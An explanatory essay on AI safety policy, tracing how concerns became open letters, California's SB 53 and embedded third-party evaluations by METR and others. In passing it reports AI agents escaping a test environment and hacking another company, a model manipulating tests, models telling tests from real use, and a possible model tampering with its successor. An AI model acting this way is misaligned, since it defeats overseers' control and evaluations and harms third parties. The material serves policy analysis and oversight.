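# How AI safety concerns become organised demands and enforceable rules

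## What does it take for a safety concern to become a binding rule?

AI safety policy is the attempt to turn worries about advanced artificial intelligence into promises, laws and penalties that change how companies build it. Most of it concerns *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which can write text and software, interpret images and carry out long tasks with little supervision. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers tend to define these models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the subject, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called *frontier developers*.

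Before releasing a model, a developer usually puts it through *evaluations*, which are structured tests of what the model can do or tends to do, including dangerous things. For example, testers might check whether the model can break into a practice computer network. The developer may run these tests itself or bring in a *third-party evaluator*, an outside organisation that tests models or inspects a company's safety work. The developer then reports the results and its safeguards in a *system card*, a document published with the model.

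A *safety framework* is a company's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a stated threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. In an international review of the evidence on AI risk, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. These policies began as *voluntary commitments*, public promises that no law required the companies to make. As of February 2026, most risk management in the industry was still voluntary.

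### The route in six steps

A worry that ends up as law with teeth passes, in the tidy version, through six steps:

1. Concern: somebody describes a way in which advanced AI could do serious harm.
2. Evidence: researchers test whether models can do it, or an incident settles the matter.
3. Shared demand: enough people ask for the same remedy that a company or a legislator has to answer yes or no.
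4. Company commitment: a developer promises the remedy in public.
5. Legal duty: a legislature makes the remedy compulsory.
6. Enforcement: an authority checks, and penalises companies that break the rule.

Few concerns move this neatly, and some skip steps. In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill about models which the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The bill therefore proposed a duty before anyone could gather evidence by evaluating the models. Both chambers passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Progress can also be reversed, because a company can withdraw a promise and a legislature can repeal a law. In the United States, federal law can also displace state law on the same subject, which is called *pre-emption*.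 SB 53 includes a clause under which it gives way wherever this happens.

A government may have good reason to make a rule without waiting for evidence. Models improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may lock in a useless rule, and one that waits may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". They also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testing can miss a dangerous ability and does not resolve the dilemma.

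People can advance a safety concern by publishing evaluations or by applying *external pressure*, meaning what campaigners, watchdogs, journalists, voters, donors and litigants do to change a company's or government's behaviour. Employees of AI companies can also use *collective organisation*, which is joint action ranging from a shared letter to a recognised trade union.

### Why a company may not bind itself

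This pressure may be necessary because frontier developers may not slow down and test more carefully on their own, even though the people who run them often express the same worries as their critics. A small example from game theory suggests why. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose between racing and caution, which means longer testing and later releases. The numbers are invented, and higher is better for the company concerned.

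| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both companies prefer mutual caution (3 each) to a mutual race (2 each), but each does better by racing whatever the other does. If B is cautious, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and end up with 2 each, even if both are sincerely concerned about safety.

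An outside penalty can make caution the better choice. Let F be the fine for racing and p the chance that an authority catches the racer. Racing then has a payoff of 4 − pF against a cautious rival and 2 − pF against a racing one, so caution is better in both cases once pF is greater than 1. A fine of 2 is enough only if the authority catches more than half of all offenders, and no fine is large enough if the authority catches nobody.

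The table's conclusion depends on the payoff of 4 for racing alone. Suppose that payoff were only 2.5, perhaps because the company would itself suffer from an accident. A company would then prefer to be cautious if its rival was cautious, and would race only if it expected the rival to race. The problem would be trust, and promises that each side can verify might be enough without any fine. People who rely on voluntary commitments are in effect assuming the lower payoff. The table also leaves out everyone except the shareholders and employees of A and B, and both companies could be content with a race that was terrible for the public.

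Some evidence suggests that at least one developer would like its rivals to be bound by the same rules as itself. Anthropic supported SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis that legislators received before voting. This fits the table, in which each company gains if a law forces both to be cautious. It also fits a more ordinary explanation. According to the law's findings, the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, so Anthropic gave up little by supporting a duty to publish them.

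### Experts and timing

Legislators who want to set such a penalty rarely understand the technology, and political scientists have long studied where they turn for help. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on international policy, defined an *epistemic community* as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share four things:

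- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would lead to which results
- standards for judging whether a claim in their field is valid
- a common policy project, to which they apply their expertise in the belief that people will be better off for it

Members of an epistemic community share a diagnosis and a remedy. They gain influence when officials are uncertain. Officials facing a problem such as the thinning of the ozone layer do not know what is happening or what their own country's interest is, so they ask specialists, who supply an interpretation as well as data. If those specialists then take posts inside ministries and international bodies, their view becomes part of how those institutions routinely work. Haas acknowledged that this influence has limits. One study in the same journal issue, on economic planning after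 the Second World War, found that expert agreement prevailed only in areas removed from political struggle. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, added that most later research had focused too narrowly on groups of scientists.

AI safety researchers only partly fit the definition. The review by Bengio and colleagues drew on more than 100 recognised experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, but by design it makes no specific policy recommendations. The researchers seem to agree on part of the problem but not on a remedy, and Haas attributes much of such groups' influence to having an agreed remedy.

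Expertise also has to arrive at the right moment. The political scientist John Kingdon, in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, described policymaking as three separate streams: problems competing for attention, proposals worked out by specialists, and politics, which includes elections, public mood and who holds office. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that, in this theory, an issue gets onto the agenda when somebody joins the three streams during a *policy window*, an often brief opportunity. Kingdon called such people *policy entrepreneurs*. They spend time, energy and money connecting a solution they already favour to a problem that has just become prominent.

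The practical lesson is to have a bill drafted before a disaster, because attention moves on quickly and legislatures are slow even when they are willing to act. Moses notes that California bills ordinarily take effect the following January, and that a faster start requires either an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote, or a special route such as an executive order.

Kingdon's idea is easy to misuse, though, because once a law has passed, anyone can look back and find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood. DeLeo and colleagues report criticism that studies applying the theory lack rigour and do not define or measure its main concepts consistently. Kingdon also built it to explain how issues reach the agenda, and later scholars extended it to decisions and implementation. A policy window may explain why a legislature took up a bill in a given year, but it is much less useful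 for predicting whether anyone will obey the resulting law.

### When is a rule enforceable?

A rule is *enforceable* if it has four parts: a duty with a named holder, a way to check compliance, an authority able to investigate, and a consequence for breach. In the payoff table, checking and investigation raise p, and the consequence is F.

The concern that an AI model could attack computer systems, for example, is well documented. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit named cybersecurity among the risks of frontier AI, and Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies which indicate that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in their operations. But these statements don't oblige anyone to act, so at this stage the concern has none of the four parts.

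Suppose a developer writes into its safety framework that it will test every model for hacking ability and hold back any model that crosses a threshold. The developer now has a duty, and outsiders can make a weak check on it by comparing the framework with the system card. But nobody outside the company can demand its records, the only consequence of breaking the promise is embarrassment, and the company may rewrite the promise whenever it likes.

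SB 53 goes further on all four parts, though unevenly.

The main duty of "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, is to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks only if a model carries them out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A criminal gang that closely directed a model through a break-in would seem to fall outside that clause, although this is the kind of misuse for which there is most evidence so far. The statute also does not limit how good at hacking a model may be before release. The company sets its own threshold and may change it later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

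Most of the checks rely on documents that the company writes about itself. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and their results, and say how far third-party evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, by default every three months. If a *critical safety incident* occurs, the company has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, deaths or injuries from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from loss of control, and certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer. An autonomous attack that defenders stopped in time would probably not count, unless the model had also deceived its developer to get around its controls. Members of the public can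 also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which may review those reports but need not. The act's new whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to manage these risks.

The act has few provisions for investigation. It grants no power to inspect a developer's models or offices, so any power to demand evidence has to come from elsewhere in California law. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, though whistleblowers can bring their own cases over retaliation. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which a company just above the revenue threshold takes in within a day. Smaller frontier developers also have duties, including reporting incidents, but the penalty clause covers only the large ones.

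The concern about hacking did become law, but the law largely requires companies to keep their own written promises and not lie about them. This is a real change from a voluntary framework, which a company could quietly ignore, but it falls far short of requiring that a model be safe against use for hacking. Much now depends on how officials implement the law, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices will matter in the rest of the country and abroad.

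### How to tell what caused a rule

Campaigners, researchers and companies often claim credit for laws or assign blame for them. Four kinds of evidence help to assess these claims.

Timing is the easiest evidence to check, but it mostly helps to rule out influence, because publication before a law was passed is only weak evidence that a paper shaped it. The review by Bengio and colleagues appeared in February 2026, months after California enacted SB 53, so it cannot have contributed to that law, however closely the two agree.

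Legislative documents can show that a safety concern reached lawmakers. In 2024, current and former AI company employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted it in the official analysis of SB 1047 and wrote that the bill sought to strengthen the companies' "weak obligations" to share what they know. So the letter reached the people handling the bill, but at most it helped a bill that already existed, because Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 1047 that February, four months before the letter.

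The influence of pressure to weaken rules is easier to trace. Legislators narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The changes included dropping a requirement for independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In this case, the changes to the text are dated and the committee's explanation identifies who wanted them.

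Legislators' stated reasons for a rule deserve some suspicion. In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener attributed the new provisions of SB 53 to the recommendations of a working group that Governor Newsom had convened. This may well be true, but Wiener also had a political reason to say it, because Newsom had vetoed the previous bill and would have to sign this one.

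The hardest part is giving a plausible account of what would have happened otherwise. The contributors to the journal issue that Haas introduced did this by following the same policymakers over time and by comparing countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not. American states allow a similar comparison, up to a point. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, compares the frontier AI laws enacted by California, New York and Illinois. But legislators in each state could read the others' bills, so the three laws are not independent trials. It also helps to consider one provision at a time. Large developers were publishing safety frameworks before SB 53 and would probably have continued for a while without it. A campaigner could claim a narrower effect, that a large developer can no longer abandon its framework without breaking the law.

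## How did researchers move from warnings to shared demands?

AI researchers were making joint public statements years before any legislature considered a bill on frontier models. The table below lists six of these statements. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked since 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology, organised four of them.

Signature counts are a poor guide to how many experts agreed. The pause letter of March 2023 had more than 1,100 signatories when Fortune (2023) reported its launch, but anyone could sign it online, and the running total on the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) later passed 30,000. The institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence had about 700 signatories when SpaceDaily published *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and later had more than 134,000. The Center for AI Safety,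 an American non-profit, was stricter with its May 2023 statement and confirmed signatories by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

| Statement | Organiser | Signatures | Request | Addressed to | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter on research priorities, January 2015 | Future of Life Institute | More than 8,000 | More research on making AI reliable and beneficial | Other researchers | $10 million in research funding from Elon Musk |
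| Asilomar principles, January 2017 | Future of Life Institute | More than 5,000 | Support for 23 principles | Researchers and developers | A non-binding endorsement by California's legislature |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | More than 30,000 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | AI labs, then governments | The labs carried on |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Hundreds | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction | Nobody in particular | Britain announced a summit eight days later |
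| Call for red lines, September 2025 | French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society | More than 300 people and 90 organisations | An enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026 | Governments | UN debates, but no agreement by early December 2026 |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | More than 134,000 | A prohibition until experts agree it is safe and the public supports it | Nobody in particular | A bill in the US Congress |

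### Early statements for other researchers

The signatories of the 2015 letter wanted their colleagues to do more safety research, and they attached a list of suitable topics. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase in the field's publications from 2015 onwards. The letter and Musk's money may have helped, but AI was also improving quickly, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published the widely read book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Juric and colleagues also found a severe lack of research into concrete AI policies, so a sympathetic legislator in 2020 would have found little to put in a bill.

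In January 2017 the institute gathered researchers at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, where they agreed on 23 principles. The organisers kept only those that at least 90% of attendees supported, which probably explains why the principles are so hard to disagree with. One is that people should plan for and manage advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources". Nobody could prove that a company had broken a principle like this, so California's legislature placed no obligation on anyone when it endorsed the list in 2018.

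### What could an official do with the 2023 statements?

The pause letter was the first of the six to contain a specific request. Signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be verifiable and to include "all key actors". Including everyone made sense given the payoffs described earlier, since a company that stopped alone would fall behind. If the labs would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

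Even an official who fully supported the pause would have struggled to enforce it. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, and nobody can measure how capable a model is before it exists, so inspectors had no clear limit to check against. Governments also had no existing authority that could halt a training run or fine a company for continuing. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) later described the pause as a call "that Silicon Valley did not heed".

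The headlines were about the pause, but further down, the letter lists measures that a legislature could more easily have adopted. These include a dedicated regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, a system of audits, and legal liability for harm that AI causes.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, says in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. Its stated aims were to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the worst risks seriously. A researcher who was privately worried, but assumed that colleagues would find the worry cranky, could now see from the list of signatories who shared the concern. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, signed. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario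 Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, also signed.

Signing was easy for the three executives because the sentence did not require them to do anything. It also did not specify a policy, so an official could have responded with a treaty, a research grant or a speech without contradicting it.

### The 2025 demands

The Global Call for AI Red Lines comes closer to an instruction. It is addressed to governments, and its signatories want an international agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. They hoped to build on the voluntary promises companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The organisers give examples of possible red lines, such as bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and on systems that can copy themselves without human permission, but they don't endorse any specific one and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

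OpenAI's chief scientist and the Chinese developer Z.ai both signed this vague text, and one or both might not have signed a more precise one. But the vagueness also leaves the hardest negotiation for later.

The organisers report contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries, and AI has become a major topic at the United Nations. Speakers raised it in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's September 2026 debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for international red lines that month, as Stanciuc reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). But it is hard to give the campaign much of the credit, because in July AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from a test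 environment and hacked another company, which would probably have put the subject on the agenda anyway.

The attention has not produced agreement. President Trump told the Assembly that his government would have nothing to do with any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). In late November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). Even that timetable ends well after the campaign's deadline.

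The superintelligence statement uses a firmer word, "prohibition", but is not addressed to anyone in particular. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Signatories would lift the prohibition only once there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in", but they do not say who would judge either condition, or what a company should stop doing today. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures, though other signatories presumably thought they were asking for a ban.

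The Future of Life Institute published a poll of Americans with the statement. It found that 64% thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not show this, because the 95% who didn't support the status quo presumably include people with no opinion. The 64% majority is better evidence of public opposition to a race.

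In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. To turn such a demand into law, the bill adds a duty, a way to check compliance and an authority, none of which the statement has.

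Unlike petitioners, the sponsors also had to deal with the fact that nobody can inspect a superintelligence that does not exist yet. Their bill would therefore also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans or to help design biological weapons. Some existing models arguably have these already, and a strict reading might outlaw products now on sale. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal between the United States and China, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban.

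### Did the 2023 statements bring about the Bletchley summit?

People who credit open letters with results can point to Britain. On June 7, 2023, eight days after the extinction statement, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety, which took place at Bletchley Park that November. Around the same time, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests frontier models.

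The timing is consistent with the extinction statement having influenced the summit. Sunak also responded publicly to the statement within days, saying that the government was looking at it very carefully. But he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on May 24, before the statement appeared, to discuss AI's risks, including existential ones.

The British AI Safety Institute began as a taskforce on large general-purpose models, which the government announced on March 13, 2023, nine days before the date on the pause letter. Neither statement can therefore have caused the original decision. The government promised the taskforce £100 million in April and turned it into the institute in November. The warnings may still have helped to make it a body that mainly tests for dangerous abilities, since the taskforce's early aims included helping British industry to build and adopt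 AI.

Neither statement contains a request for a summit or a testing institute, and Sunak had other reasons to act. ChatGPT had made AI front-page news, and the British government, now outside the European Union, was looking for an issue to lead on. The statements probably made it easier to hold a summit about catastrophic risks in particular, which would have seemed eccentric for a prime minister a year earlier. But Britain would very likely have set up an institute without them.

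*The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) describes the institutes as the main success of this period, because they gave governments expertise while provoking far less opposition than regulation did. They had no power to block a model's release, which may explain why they met so little opposition. In 2025 both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

### How the safety community gained its authority

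*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) made an early prediction that governments would listen to AI researchers. It treats them as an epistemic community, the kind of expert network that Haas described, and notes that they had access to senior politicians and executives. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines how people concerned with AI's gravest risks formed a narrower group.

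The study is an ethnography, a close description of how a group lives and works. It covers four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. In the typical path it describes, a computer science student joins a university club, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and decides to work on AI risk. The student then takes a job at a company that builds language models and keeps up with safety research through the same forums. Many members share the ideas of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and of longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. They bring these ideas to their jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations.

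Money helped researchers move from warnings to shared demands. In Hendrix's podcast interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Ahmed said that the team began work in 2022 because Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, was giving large sums to the field. Some of the grants freed computer science professors from teaching for a semester, and Ahmed thought that recipients did not always look into the ideas behind the funding. Jacob Metcalf, another critic of the movement, estimated in the same interview that it spent $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress.

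This account is convincing on how the community recruits people but weaker on why governments listened, because Ahmed and colleagues deliberately studied only one community. Another group with similar forums and grants might have had no influence. The community's year of great public influence also came just after it lost its most prominent donor, Bankman-Fried, whose company went bankrupt in late 2022. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 may have mattered more.

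AI safety experts also disagree with each other more than their critics sometimes suppose. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 of them. Many thought the main danger was a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals, but the interviewers found more disagreement with standard views like this one than they had expected. Given this disagreement, so many leading figures may have been able to sign a one-sentence statement partly because it proposed no policy.

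### Did future risks crowd out present harms?

Some of the civil-society groups at Bletchley objected to the summit's priorities. In the AI Now Institute's *As leaders look to international dialogues, civil society summit attendees urge prioritizing*, they pointed to AI systems that already affected people's pay, access to social benefits and treatment at borders. They wanted governments to begin by enforcing existing laws, and then to require independent testing, create legal liability and let regulators impose sanctions. They argued that a country without institutions to handle current problems would be unprepared for future ones. They also complained that few civil-society groups had been invited, and that treating a narrow part of the industry as the main experts would give it even more power.

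This was far better than the extinction statement as a list of things for officials to do. Ahmed has since made a related complaint in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, saying that work on everyday harms receives far less funding than the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at most tasks.

The usual reply is that governments can do both. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said when it launched the extinction statement that the world needed to address both the threat to human existence and immediate risks such as misinformation. That does not show that officials will do both. There is some better evidence about the public. In a study published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people and found that reading about AI as an existential threat did not make participants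 less worried about its present harms. But the experiments did not cover ministers' time or donors' money, which are more obviously limited. The critics' objection to the summit's guest list seems reasonable.

The two camps disagree more about which risks matter most than about remedies. The pause letter and the civil-society statement both propose independent testing, liability and stronger regulators. The examples in the 2025 call for red lines include mass surveillance and child abuse material alongside self-copying AI.

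### Did early warnings about biological weapons cost advocates credibility?

Leicht accepts that the risks are real but criticises how advocates presented them. Advocates talked about AI helping terrorists to create pathogens because this made an abstract danger vivid to policymakers. They usually hedged, but hedges get lost in short meetings and press coverage, so some decision-makers came away more alarmed than the evidence justified. When tests then suggested that current models added little danger, the advocates' credibility suffered.

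Early tests found little evidence that language models help people plan biological attacks. In January 2024 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found no statistically significant difference in viability between plans by teams with access to the models and plans by teams without it. The same month, OpenAI reported that access gave at most a mild benefit in an experiment with 100 participants.

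The evidence has since become more worrying, though not uniformly. The review by Bengio and colleagues reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. But a laboratory study from the same year was less alarming. Active Site, a research organisation, gave 153 novices tasks similar to those needed to produce a virus. About 5% of those with access to AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences were not statistically significant either, and models have improved a great deal since.

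The warnings of 2023 therefore look premature, though they may yet turn out to be right, and it is unclear how much damage they did. Leicht gives no example of an official who stopped listening, and politicians still use the argument. France cited biological and chemical misuse when it brought AI to the Security Council in September 2026, and Sanders and Casar addressed AI help with weapons design in their bill. But these politicians already favoured stronger oversight, and early warnings may have put off others who never said so in public.

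## What do published evaluations let outsiders demand?

The advocates who warned politicians about biological weapons in 2023 had few test results to cite. Developers now publish many, and critics can use them to ask for much narrower measures than a pause.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It shared the report and some unpublished material with METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended a bigger sample, better questions and other kinds of evidence, and it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

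METR could ask for all this only because Anthropic had shared its argument. But METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. The criticism therefore gave Anthropic a reason to improve its argument, but not to handle the model differently.

### From a threat to a published claim

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that would make a catastrophe more likely. Evaluators begin with a *threat model*, a description of how the harm would happen. They choose tasks that should reveal the relevant ability, score the model on them, and compare the result with a threshold. The company then publishes a claim about the risk.

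Anthropic's next Risk Report, from August 2026, contains a good example, again about automated research. Unlike a system card, which comes out with a particular model, the report covers several models, including one that Anthropic had not released. The threat from automated research is that AI does more and more of the work of building the next AI, so that models become powerful faster than anyone can make them safe. Researchers call the extreme case *recursive self-improvement*.

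One of Anthropic's tests measures how well a model can substitute for the company's own researchers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5, and 62.8% for the unreleased "Model 2". These scores are hard to interpret. Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview on this test, but it generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview on 38 difficult software tasks in METR's evaluation (2026). Nobody can work out from the scores how much faster Anthropic's research has become.

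The threshold concerned speed. In the public version of the report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

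In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone with only the public version of Anthropic's report would reasonably have concluded that they had not, while the private version makes the two possibilities seem closer to equally likely.

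METR also made its own estimate, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. METR found that an index of models' scores on standard tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

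METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, that is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old rate. Anthropic could then be very close to a threshold for overall progress but some way below one for the speed-up due to AI. Outsiders can reasonably demand that a company specify in advance which of these it will measure, and publish its estimate with the uncertainty.

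The table below separates what an outsider can check in an evaluation like this from what rests on the company's word.

| Part of the evaluation | What an outsider can check | What rests on the company's word |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Whether the reasoning holds up | Whether staff have seen warning signs inside the company |
| Test | How released models do on similar public tasks | The private tasks, the scoring and all results for unreleased models |
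| Threshold | Whether the company has changed the wording | How the company measures itself against it |
| Published claim | Whether it fits the other published numbers | Whether it fits the private ones |

Giving METR access only partly solves the problem in the right-hand column. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a decent reason, since publishing ways to do AI research faster would intensify the race that worries people. But because of the redactions, the public has to trust METR on points where it used to have to trust Anthropic.

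### How close can a tester get?

Anyone can test a model once it is on sale or its developer has made the weights public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models since March 2023. METR produced three of them without any involvement from the developer, all on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. Such testing needs nobody's permission, but by the time testers find a problem, the public already has the model.

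Testing before release gives the company a chance to act on the results, but it also makes the tester dependent on the company's schedule. In April 2025, METR complained that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR had already seen the model trying to manipulate tests in its own favour. A year later, the 38 tasks METR ran on Mythos 5 were not enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic before being confident.

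Some dangers also arise long before a company has a finished model to test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that developers use new models internally long before release, and that a model with bad aims might use this time to tamper with its successor. The risk also depends heavily on whether the company monitors all its internal models, which a tester cannot find out by sending questions to one of them.

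This is the argument for letting evaluators work inside the company. METR tried a version of this arrangement between February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents used inside these companies could escape their developers' control. Redaction was a much smaller problem than it later was at Anthropic. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies withheld nothing important to METR's conclusions. The later work at Anthropic concerned how quickly the company is improving its models, which is probably more commercially sensitive.

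### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and called on rivals to do the same. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. On October 15 Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). On November 16 OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with four organisations. OpenAI calls them *embedded assessors* because their staff work within the company.

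| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, with six staff using internal tools | Its risk assessments, with no company veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, with six staff for four months | Two reports on methods, conclusions and limitations |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and possibly its monitoring later | Its findings, under OpenAI's protocols |
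| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, over six weeks | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | Findings as the work progresses |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions. METR may disclose that Anthropic has required redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. The evaluators at OpenAI have similar protections. Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

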